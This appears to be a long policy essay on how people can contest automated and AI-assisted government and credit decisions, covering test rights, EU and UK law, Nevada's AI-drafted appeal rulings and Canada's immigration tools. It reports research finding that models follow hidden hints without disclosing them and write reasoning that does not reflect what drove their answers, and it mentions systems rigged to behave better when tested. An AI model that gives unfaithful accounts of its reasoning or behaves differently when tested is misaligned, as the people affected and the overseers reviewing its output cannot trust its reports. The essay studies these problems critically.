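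In Stewart's example, hiring software scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This would entitle her to an appeal, in which the employer would have to justify the difference. She could also appeal if a change that should not matter moved her by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking of applicants, even if the result stayed the same.

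Aisha could enter €1,200 instead of €2,000 and see the refusal turn into an approval. She would then need only a letter from the car lender. Testing would not help the former student, who already knows which fact matters but cannot prove it.

Critics worry that applicants would game the system. Stewart replies that 50 tests could cover less than 1 per cent of the possible inputs to a typical model, and that American civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords since 1968 without causing widespread gaming. The comparison is imperfect because those groups look for discrimination by race and similar characteristics, which applicants cannot easily change. A simple rule is also much easier to discover than a complex model. Aisha could find the €1,600 limit to the nearest euro in 11 tests by repeatedly halving the range. Discovering the limit would do little harm if the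 bank checks applicants' documents, but discovering a rule used in fraud detection could do serious harm, so Stewart would let only licensed representatives run tests there.

Organisations could cheat too, for example by programming a system to behave better when it detects a test. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators.

Trade secrecy is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because the person would see only scores, not the model. Still, Huang and Grote warn that with enough queries someone could reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information from it. They therefore support limiting the number of tests, while accepting that a lower limit makes useful evidence harder to find. Many people would not know what to test, so Huang and Grote also want case workers to help them, which would require funding.

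Stewart estimates that the testing facilities would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of deploying a system. This estimate leaves out the cost of the appeals that the tests would generate. According to Stewart, about 8 per cent of altered inputs would move a person by 20 percentile points or more. If the results were independent, someone who tried ten changes would have a 57 per cent chance of at least one shift that large, and someone who used all 50 would be almost certain to get one. With the proposed threshold of 15 points, the chances would be higher. Nearly anyone who kept testing could therefore obtain grounds for an appeal, whether or not the decision was wrong. A right to test could lower rebuttal costs but considerably raise adjudication costs.

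### What the law provides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a machine makes without human involvement. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected can usually demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Freiesleben and colleagues quote Kaminski and Urban's remark that the regulation "barely articulated" this right to contest. The right makes it easier to start a challenge, but Article 22 does not specify what evidence she should receive or who bears the burden of proof.

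The EU's Court of Justice strengthened these rights in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An applicant can therefore use her rights against the agency, which saves her some work because the lender may not know how the agency calculated her score.

The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of 2025 concerned a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. Metikoš and van Domselaar quote the court's finding that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", whose main purpose is to let them contest the decision. The company must explain in understandable terms which personal data it used and how, and a mathematical formula is not enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court must see it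 and decide how much to disclose. The ruling makes a decision easier to rebut if the company reveals the actual figures. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to describe how different data would have changed the result. Telling Aisha how a different income would have changed her result would not help her find the car loan.

She would do better to use another GDPR right, which lets people get a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, normally for free. A single request could reveal the €800 entry. This right probably reduces her rebuttal cost more than any of the others.

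The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR that could weaken it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that organisations could refuse or charge for access requests not made solely for data protection purposes. This might include requests for evidence to use in an appeal. The proposal would also make it easier to automate decisions about contracts, although EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft by the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and are entering negotiations on the final text. The existing rights apply in the meantime.

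Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that extends to decisions a person makes with the help of a high-risk AI system, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (*Article 86, EU AI Act*). This would help someone who didn't know software was involved, but it would tell Aisha little, since she already knows that an automated system refused her because of her ratio.

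People may not be able to use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the amendments of July 2026 left unchanged any date they did not specifically address. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists no change to Article 86. But the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, migration and essential services until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Since Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, an organisation might argue that it does not have to give an explanation before then.

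In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that allow automated decisions in more circumstances but set stricter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must still inform people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, these rules make it easier to start a challenge but don't give the person a way to test the system. A British applicant in Aisha's position would also have to request her file to find the car loan.

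## Reasons written by AI and review by humans

Even someone who can see her file and test the system usually has to start from the reasons in the letter she received. If those are not why the decision-maker ruled against her, she may answer all of them without addressing the real reason. Language models make this more likely, as in the taxi driver's case, where a model wrote the reasons for refusing him after the officer had already decided.

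### The grounds of a decision and the reasons in the letter

Suppose Lena, a hotel cleaner, quits her job and claims unemployment benefit. People who quit can receive it if they had "good cause", meaning a reason that would make a reasonable person leave after reasonable efforts to keep the job. The hotel had moved Lena to night shifts, as her contract allowed. She texted her supervisor twice to ask for day shifts, but did not use the formal procedure in the staff handbook. Her sister looked after her seven-year-old son for five weeks, and then Lena left.

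The official who reads the file remembers other cleaners who quit in spring and claimed benefit all summer. She decides that Lena is doing the same and types "refuse" into a language model. Her suspicion is the reason for the refusal, so an honest report would state it, and Lena could respond by showing her recent job applications. Instead, the model writes an after-the-fact justification. It could have written an equally good one if the official had typed "grant".

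| Fact in the file | Draft that grants the claim | Draft that refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel moved her to nights | This was a major change to the job she had accepted | Her contract allowed the change |
| She texted her supervisor twice | She raised the problem with the person who set her hours | She left before she had a definite answer |
| She did not use the formal procedure | Her texts had already given the hotel a chance to respond | She ignored the procedure meant for this problem |
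| Her sister helped for five weeks | She tried to make the new hours work | She had childcare available |

Neither draft misstates a fact. A language model continues a text to fit what came before, including the instruction about the outcome. It has learned from decisions of both kinds, so it can produce the phrases that usually accompany either outcome.

The justification may still be right, since perhaps Lena should have used the formal procedure. An honest report can also describe a mistake, as when Aisha's bank gave the ratio it had calculated from false figures. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test for AI reasoning, likewise counts an explanation as faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, even if the explanation contains a wrong calculation.

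Lena might spend weeks getting proof that the formal procedure takes two months, and the same official could still refuse her because the suspicion remains. A tribunal that decides the case afresh would not have to share that suspicion, but she would first have to reach the tribunal.

Models have less freedom to justify either outcome when the rule is definite. If Lena had applied three weeks after a strict deadline, a draft granting the claim would have to omit or misstate the date. After-the-fact justification is therefore a bigger problem under standards such as "good cause" and "reasonable efforts" than under age limits and deadlines.

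### Does a model's stated reasoning match what drove its answer?

An official might also ask the model to decide the case and explain why. Many models write out a chain of thought, a step-by-step account of their reasoning, before they answer. This looks like an accurate description of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested whether it is.

In a common test, researchers ask a model a question twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them. In Lena's file, an official's note that reads "looks like a summer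 claim" could work as a hint.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues (2023) asked for answers without reasoning, or inserted errors into the reasoning to see if the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the written steps may have had little effect on it. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* calls "performative".

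However, Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025) found that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length, were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. That comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of multiple-choice questions. Accounts conflict on whether larger models are more or less faithful.

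These findings suggest that a model's explanation of a long benefit calculation deserves more trust than its explanation of why Lena lacked good cause, because the model could have based the second answer on a single cue. But most of the tests use quiz questions, not refusal letters. The model may write a refusal letter in a separate pass, which would put the letter further from the model's reasoning.

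*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test better suited to individual decisions. The test involves changing the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation and running the model again. If the unused procedure is given as the decisive reason for refusing Lena's claim, the agency can add a formal request to the file and rerun it. A second refusal would show that something else was enough for the claim to be refused. The agency could do this in seconds, but Lena would need something like the right to test that Stewart proposes.

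### How closely do people check AI drafts?

Agencies usually respond to these worries by promising that a human will review every draft. The evidence on such reviews is mixed, and little of it comes from studies of officials deciding real cases.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Those who worked without a chatbot got 49 per cent right. The others saw chatbot suggestions, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53 to 100 per cent. The most accurate suggestions raised scores by 27 percentage points.

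On easy questions, which about three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly, a wrong suggestion from the chatbot cut accuracy by roughly two-thirds, though only four easy questions entered this comparison. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They also rejected good advice, getting only 65 per cent of the hard questions right when every suggestion was correct. Because they couldn't distinguish good suggestions from bad ones, telling them to be more sceptical would not necessarily help.

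Citations can make it harder for human reviewers to reject wrong advice from AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a language model, and the model raised their accuracy from 71 to 83 per cent. Physicians who had been right resisted the model's wrong advice 92 per cent of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35 per cent of the time when it had one. Citations also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice, which they adopted 77 per cent of the time with a citation and 34 per cent without. Answers with citations may have differed in other ways too. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who relies on human review, because official letters nearly always cite a law.

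Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey signed rulings that staff had drafted with AI, then withdrew them after the parties pointed out made-up quotations and allegations, according to the R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. These cases came to light because the parties checked, and they don't show how often judges miss such errors. Many judges also avoid AI. PYMNTS reported a survey of 112 federal judges in which 38 per cent had never used it in their judicial role.

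The form of the help also matters. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI help for people reporting illegal online content, who had to pick the legal provision that applied. One version gave conventional explanations of the AI's answer, and another gave "evaluative" help, which presents evidence for and against the options. When the AI was wrong, people with evaluative help chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people moved towards a model's guess without becoming more accurate overall, but those who also saw arguments did better when the guess was wrong. An official who saw both columns of Lena's table would probably review her case better than one who saw only the refusal.

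### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada planned to use AI drafts at the appeal stage, where claimants expect somebody to correct the first decision. The state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation began working with Google in 2023, when more than 40,000 appeals were waiting. Under the plan, a referee, who decides the case, holds a hearing. Google's model then reads the transcript and documents, looks up state law and earlier appeals, and drafts a ruling for the referee to sign. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) reports an estimate that this would cut the work from three hours to five minutes.

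Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that when a referee disagrees with the AI's draft, the referee revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. This may help the agency find faults in the model, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings depend on a very cursory review.

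There are conflicting accounts of the system's launch. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) quotes Carl Stanfield, Nevada DETR's chief information officer, describing a working system that drafts a ruling in two minutes and leaves the referee three to five minutes of checking. The agency called the early results "nothing short of transformational" in its award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), and claimed that decisions took up to 75 per cent less time.

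In March 2026, however, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the agency had been testing the tool on old appeals and would start using it in the coming weeks. Poor accuracy had delayed the launch. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong state law or missed documents, but the agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed these faults. The 2025 claims may have described trials. Stanfield also credited the project with nearly clearing the backlog, but Sewell had told Gizmodo in 2024, soon after the state approved the contract, that fewer than 5,000 of the old appeals remained. Most of the reduction therefore came before the tool could have contributed much.

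By March 2026 the expected time savings had shrunk too. The agency's spokesperson said human review could add 10 to 30 minutes to the five minutes for drafting. An appeal that used to take three hours would then take 15 to 35 minutes, which is still a large saving, but simple appeals that had taken as little as ten minutes would take longer than before. Drafting is only part of the delay. Spears, in *Nevada's unemployment system back online with new upgrade*, describes a claimant who had waited months for a hearing.

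The contract required the tool to make decisions that state workers judged correct 90 per cent of the time. At exactly that rate, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts, and if referees caught half of them, 50 claimants or employers would receive a wrong ruling. Knowing whether this is better or worse than what referees achieve alone would require their own error rate. Referees have an advantage over the caseworkers in Los Angeles because they heard the witnesses themselves.

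*Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, says that the agency has since rolled out the tool, and that claimants cannot opt out and may not know about it. Nevada does not appear to have published results from live cases, such as how often referees change the drafts or how long they spend on them.

### Why a court may not correct a wrong draft

Suppose Lena appeals in Nevada and says at the hearing, "I did tell my manager about the nights." The transcription software writes "I didn't tell my manager". The model drafts a finding that she never raised the problem, and the referee, who held 20 hearings that week, signs it.

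Lena can go to court, but Elizabeth Carmona of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own on questions of fact. If the transcript supports the referee's finding, the judge will probably let the finding stand. Lena would do better to challenge the transcript, if a recording of the hearing still exists and she knows to ask for it.

A plausible finding with some support in the record is much harder to undo than an obvious error. If the draft had cited a statute that does not exist, any lawyer could have found the error in minutes, and the court would not have had to defer to the referee on it. Invented facts can be obvious too, like the job duties in a Canadian immigration refusal described in the next section.

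Courts defer to a referee's findings of fact because the referee heard the witnesses and weighed their testimony. If the model weighed the testimony and the referee only signed the decision, that reason no longer applies, but the court can't tell this from the signature. It would also struggle to find out what happened. Matthew Dahl, who studies the accuracy of legal AI, told Gizmodo that it is hard to capture a model's state at a particular moment and examine it later.

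### Must a person do the reasoning?

Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argues in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025) that accurate drafts would not be enough, because most official decisions require a responsible person to consider the arguments and work out the reasons. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes cases, such as a fishing licence or a traffic ticket with video of the car passing a red light, as long as people can appeal to a human.

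Supporters of AI drafting compare the model to a clerk who writes a memo for a judge. Pasquale answers that clerks have some experience of the world to which they apply legal reasoning, while a model only predicts words. It has no experience to help it understand what losing an income means to the claimant.

His other answer comes from an Australian duty of active consideration. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a dispute over a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island, First Nations women objected that the land was sacred. A statute required the minister, Robert Tickner, to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary of them. The Federal Court held that this was not enough. Justice Burchett wrote that a minister may have help identifying the facts and arguments but has to evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel said that a minister who reads only a summary considers "someone else's view"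 of the representations.

If the case were applied to AI, a model could sort documents and point out the main arguments, but the official would have to know what Lena said and decide how much it counts. A Nevada referee who listened at the hearing would know what Lena said. Whether the referee also decided how much it counts would depend on whether she had made up her mind before reading the draft.

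The duty came from a statute that gave the task to the minister personally, so it does not automatically apply to every official who signs a letter. Pasquale also accepts that a minister need not read every page, citing a later case with more than 700 pages of submissions. American courts mainly ask whether the agency explained its decision, which a model can do well. According to the R Street Institute, a bill that passed the California Senate in January 2026 would bar judges from delegating decisions to AI. But a judge who signs an AI draft can say she made the decision herself.

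Pasquale concedes that it is very difficult to tell afterwards whether someone considered the losing side's arguments. He cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who had doubts about "thoughtfulness audits" because rubber-stamping is hard to define and audits cost money. Lena would have to do more to rebut the decision if she also had to prove that nobody had thought about her case.

An official who signs a finished draft also loses the discipline of writing reasons. People expect that discipline to keep judges closer to the law, according to *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025).

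### The case for AI-written reasons

Many officials don't think each case through, although Pasquale compares AI with one who does. A standard paragraph pasted into a thousand letters shows no more thought about Lena than a model's draft does. Samaha described rubber-stamping as an old practice and thought it sometimes justified when people have too much work. Human investigators in Michigan had handled many of the fraud findings that the agency later reversed. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44 per cent of food stamp denials are wrong.

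Careful human reasons can also be after-the-fact justifications. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), 31 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal. The researchers varied whether a precedent favoured the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons. They wrote about precedent and policy, and may not have known what had moved them.

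In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to the language model GPT-4o, 25 times in each of the four versions. Where the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction every time, while about 40 per cent of the judges did. Sympathy had no significant effect on the model, so there was no such effect for its reasons to leave out. In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 made no legal errors in an experiment first run on 61 federal judges.

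These results weaken the claim that a model cannot apply law to facts. They do not show that it would serve Lena better, because "good cause" requires the kind of judgement counted as irrelevant or erroneous in these experiments. Posner and Saran leave open whether strict rule-following makes a better judge. The model was also free to choose the outcome, so the experiments did not test drafts written to support an official's instruction.

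AI can also help the people who receive decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that government faces a trade-off between capability and accountability. It needs expertise to handle complex problems, but courts and the public cannot easily follow what experts do. The law therefore came to require records and reasons, which became a burden themselves. A recent revision of one American air quality standard took three years and a 200-page preamble to change a single number.

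Nicholas Caputo thinks AI could make government "scrutable", meaning that outsiders could understand a decision and identify who was responsible for it. A court or citizen could use a model to search a huge record, translate the technical parts and identify the assumptions behind the result. Lena could use one to learn what "good cause" means, that the letter doesn't address her texts, and how to appeal. This would make the refusal easier for her to rebut, even if an AI had also written it.

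Caputo would pair this with three legal changes. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests and versions. A major change to a system would require new legal process, as a change to a rule does. Courts would defer to agencies for having audited their systems against set standards, rather than for their expertise. One audit could cover many decisions, so oversight would cost less per case.

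That last saving could hurt people whose cases are decided wrongly. If a system passes its audit with 97 per cent of decisions correct, 3,000 of every 100,000 are still wrong. A court that gave weight to the audit in an individual appeal would make those decisions harder to overturn. Audits seem more useful for deciding whether an agency may use a system than for deciding whether Lena had good cause to quit.

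AI help for citizens is promising but not yet reliable. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a set of 459 questions about food stamps, the best model listed answered 77 per cent correctly, although newer models have since come out. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of ten food stamp applicants who used an AI helper, warns that wrong answers could lead people to misjudge whether they qualify. Lena could lose her appeal if an AI explained the deadline wrongly.

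### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The largest trial so far took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. A district with median exposure to judges who had both the assistant and training in its use resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. The judges' opinions contained more AI-written text and scored slightly higher on measures of writing quality, and appeals fell slightly.

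The trial is good evidence that AI can reduce adjudication costs, but weaker evidence about accuracy, since more persuasive reasons could also discourage people from appealing wrong decisions. The training steered judges towards polishing and summarising text rather than having the model write whole documents, so the trial did not test a system like Nevada's.

Magesh and colleagues built a tool that suggests questions for Colorado unemployment officials to ask claimants and employers, and tested it in a randomised trial on old cases. Officials liked the tool, but those who used it did no better than those who worked without it. Both groups got much better results than those in the agency's past records, perhaps because people take more care when they know they are in a study. A comparison with past records alone would therefore have made the tool look effective. Nevada's comparison of AI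 drafting times with past drafting times cannot rule out a similar effect, and it does not measure accuracy.

To test directly for rubber-stamping, researchers could take 400 old appeals and randomly attach a draft granting the claim to half and a draft refusing it to the other half. If referees granted 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, the draft would have determined the result in about 40 per cent of cases. Other referees could write their own rulings on the same files, and experts who had seen no drafts could judge which rulings were right. Once the system was in use, an agency would also need to check a random sample of unchallenged rulings. American unemployment agencies already audit a random sample of their initial decisions every quarter.

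If referees with drafts made fewer errors than referees without them, and the draft's outcome hardly influenced them, the practical objection to Nevada's plan would be weak. Pasquale's objection would remain, because he thinks people are owed a human's consideration even when a machine would reach the same result. An agency could partly meet it by having the referee write down the result and the main reason before seeing any draft. This would take a few minutes per case and leave a record to compare with the finished letter.

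## Immigration refusals and their review

Unlike a claimant in Nevada, who can at least speak to the referee who decides the appeal, visa applicants usually never meet the officer handling their case. If the officer refuses the visa, often no tribunal can decide the case afresh. Much of the evidence on how software affects such refusals comes from Canada, where the courts have ruled on several refusals that officers prepared with a processing tool.

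### Why a refusal is hard to contest

Suppose Farah, an accountant in Lahore, applies for a Canadian study permit to take a master's degree in data analytics. An officer at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refuses because the degree does not seem a logical next step in her career. According to IRCC's *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, applicants have to satisfy the officer that they meet the requirements. The officer therefore does not have to prove the reason for refusal, and any remaining doubt counts against Farah.

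Some Canadian immigration decisions can be reviewed on their merits. A citizen whose spouse is refused can usually appeal to a tribunal, for example, but Farah cannot. She can apply again or ask IRCC to reconsider, which it may decline to do. She can also seek judicial review in the Federal Court, but she first needs the court's permission, called leave. She has 60 days to apply for leave, compared with 15 for someone refused inside Canada. In those 60 days, she has to find a Canadian lawyer from abroad and work out why the officer refused her.

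IRCC has recently made the second task easier. Applicants used to have to request the officer's notes separately from the refusal letter. IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025) announces that the department now encloses the notes with most refusals, starting with temporary visas and permits in July 2025 and extending to permanent residence in May 2026. IRCC may remove sensitive passages, and few people would guess how to get the complete notes without a lawyer. If Farah goes to court, IRCC advises her to state that she has not received the reasons, even though she has the notes, because this lets the court request the complete version.

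Applying again is not always possible. JURIST's *Canada dispatch* (2026) describes foreign graduates of Canadian institutions whose work permit applications lacked some documents. By the time IRCC refused them, the 180-day application window had closed. IRCC told one graduate, through a member of parliament, to reapply with the right documents. An immigration lawyer told another that the deadline made this impossible and that the graduate could only ask for a discretionary reconsideration. Neither graduate was in Canada while IRCC reviewed the application.

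### How Chinook helps officers write refusals

Since 2018, IRCC officers have used Chinook, a tool IRCC staff built in Microsoft Excel, to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. The department's main case system spreads an application over many screens that load slowly, particularly in overseas offices with poor internet connections. Chinook copies the information into one window. According to a government affidavit cited in Meurrens's *Chinook*, officers can see several applications on one spreadsheet and complete administrative steps for them in batches.

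Officers can also enter risk indicators and keywords that flag certain applications. A keyword may help an applicant, for instance by marking a wedding or conference that requires a quick decision. IRCC does not release the keywords linked to risk because it believes doing so could help people commit fraud.

Chinook's fourth module is the part most relevant to appeals. The Federal Court describes it as giving officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt to the applicant. An officer who doubts Farah's plans can select a standard paragraph in seconds. When officers open Chinook, they see an instruction to write an individual note if the generated one does not reflect their reasons, but that takes longer.

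IRCC's *Processing aids* reports that Chinook has enabled offices to process up to 35 per cent more applications. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024) cites a December 2020 sample study that found an efficiency gain of 18 to 30 per cent. IRCC attributes the gain to faster screens and says officers review applications as thoroughly as before. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, doubts this. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, she points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application.

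Chinook reduces the work of justifying a refusal with a spreadsheet and stock paragraphs. It is not AI and does not recommend decisions, but it displays notes from separate automated systems, some of which use machine learning, that sort applications. These systems can approve part of a straightforward application but cannot refuse one.

According to Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*, most immigration lawyers first heard of the tool through an affidavit in the case of Abigail Ocran, whose study permit application IRCC had refused. Officers had been using it for about three years by then. Many applicants in that time could not have raised it in court because neither they nor their lawyers knew it existed.

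### What the court checks

Canadian courts review most official decisions for reasonableness, under the standard the Supreme Court set out in *Vavilov* (2019). A decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible, meaning that a judge can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the result. If the reasons for refusing Farah fail this test, the judge normally sends her application to another officer instead of granting the permit.

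A refusal can survive judicial review even if the officer's reasons are brief. In *Safarian* (2023), the notes on a refused study permit consisted mostly of standard language that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond held that standard language is not improper in itself, as long as the court can understand the conclusion and see that the officer considered the facts. But he set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) surveys this and other cases and finds that challenges to Chinook itself have generally failed, while applicants who showed that an officer had ignored their evidence have often won.

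In *Haghshenas* (2023), an officer in Turkey refused a work permit because he was not satisfied that the applicant would leave Canada when it expired. The applicant argued that IRCC had used AI, through Chinook, and should explain how. The court upheld the refusal, finding that the use of AI was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. IRCC has cited the ruling in its briefings as confirmation that an officer's use of Chinook does not matter. Karas and Asadi read it more narrowly, as a rejection of general objections to the tool. On their reading, an applicant could still succeed by showing that Chinook caused a particular error, such as overlooked evidence.

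The applicants in *Mehrara* (2024), who were challenging refusals of a study permit and a related visa, made a far more detailed attempt. They filed a 1,105-page affidavit by Will Tao, an immigration lawyer, about Chinook. The court accepted most of it as expert evidence, according to CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers. Justice Battista set the refusals aside, but for a reason that did not require the affidavit. The officer had doubted the logic of the study plan without addressing detailed evidence of how it fitted the applicant's education, work and business plans.

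The applicants had also asked for the officer's working notes and the underlying spreadsheet. Daly's *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the judge's view that an officer's "thoughts are only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to a review of the reasons. Justice Battista warned, however, that systematically deleting the material Chinook generates may not be good practice, particularly if that material included risk indicators.

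This approach makes some refusals easy to rebut. In *Khan*, the Federal Court (2025) reviewed an officer's refusal of a study permit. The officer had cited the applicant's "modest academic achievement", the course's place in his career and the availability of similar courses in Pakistan. Justice Battista found all three reasons unjustified without anyone having to explain a spreadsheet, and he ruled orally on the day of the judgment.

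But it leaves applicants with little recourse if the stated reasons are not the real ones. Suppose a risk keyword led Farah's officer to suspect her, and he then chose a paragraph about her career as the stated reason. She could win by showing that the paragraph ignores her study plan, but the next officer might see the same keyword. To challenge the keyword itself, she would have to prove that it affected the result. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, points out that applicants bear this burden even though they often cannot get the information they would need.

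The approach also depends on officers writing poor reasons. Standard paragraphs are easy to attack because they do not mention the applicant's evidence. A language model could write Farah a page that mentions her employer's letter, her study plan and her salary, and explains why each leaves the officer in doubt. She could not then use the argument that won *Mehrara*, even if the officer had spent the same two minutes on her file.

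### A refusal based on someone else's job

IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister dated 12 February, says that the department does not permit generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". It also lists "creating summaries" among the department's uses of generative AI.

Later that month, IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. The refusal letter said that her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. It described those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. She had never done any of this work or claimed to (Powell, 2026, *When AI gets it wrong*).

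A disclaimer in the letter said that generative AI had helped process her application. The Toronto Star, which broke the story in March, believed this was IRCC's first such disclosure in a refusal. According to haroldbasset's post *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the Star's report, the disclaimer also said that an officer had verified all generated content and that AI had not been used to make or recommend the decision.

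Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, could not understand how any human being could have made the decision. He believed that the software had "hallucinated" the job description, and wanted to see what the officer had seen. IRCC replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no part in the decision-making process. After Vukelic asked for reconsideration, the department reopened the file, as Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026) reports. (The headline gets her nationality wrong.)

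IRCC has not publicly explained where the electrical work came from. A model may have invented it, or someone may have mixed up two files. Either way, the officer's check failed, because comparing the description with her application would have revealed the mistake immediately.

IRCC's denial may be accurate in the sense that no software recommended a refusal. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published the same month, classes summaries as "administrative tasks not part of the decision-making process" and rates them low-risk. It allows AI to flag simple, low-risk files for faster approval, but not to refuse applications or recommend refusing them. IRCC also promises in it that staff will rigorously validate AI-generated information against reliable sources.

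Summarising is hard to separate from deciding, because a summary can determine the result of an application without recommending anything. This can happen when an officer relies on the summary to learn an applicant's job and the application depends on that job. A safer rule would classify a summary by what the officer uses it for. A summary that helps route an email carries little risk, but an officer should not refuse anyone over a fact in a summary without finding that fact in the original documents.

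Adé was in a relatively good position to contest the refusal. She was working in Canada, had a lawyer and could disprove the finding with the application she had already sent. If the summary had credited her with 11 months of qualifying work instead of the 12 she had, the error would have looked like an ordinary judgement about her records, and she might have needed new letters from her employer to correct it.

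Invented material in a decision does not prove that AI wrote it. In November 2026, the Federal Court ruled on a refugee board's decision to remove the refugee status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. The board had relied on a quotation, supposedly from a Federal Court ruling, that said judges in Canada regularly treat criminal harassment as serious enough to rule out refugee status. The quotation appears in none of the court's rulings, and it concerned the central question in the case. Justice Grant sent the case back. The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, attributed the error to carelessness and said he did not believe AI was involved (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*). The board forbids its members to use AI when they decide cases. Its decision dated from 2024, so the man waited about two years for a court to correct it.

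### Britain's asylum tools

The UK Home Office has tested language models on asylum claims, a more complicated kind of case. One tool summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview. Another searches the department's policy notes on conditions in different countries and summarises what it finds. Caseworkers still decide whether to grant asylum.

The Home Office published an evaluation of the pilots in 2025. It estimated that the interview tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case and the policy tool 37 minutes. It also found that 9 per cent of the interview summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the evaluators removed these from the pilot.

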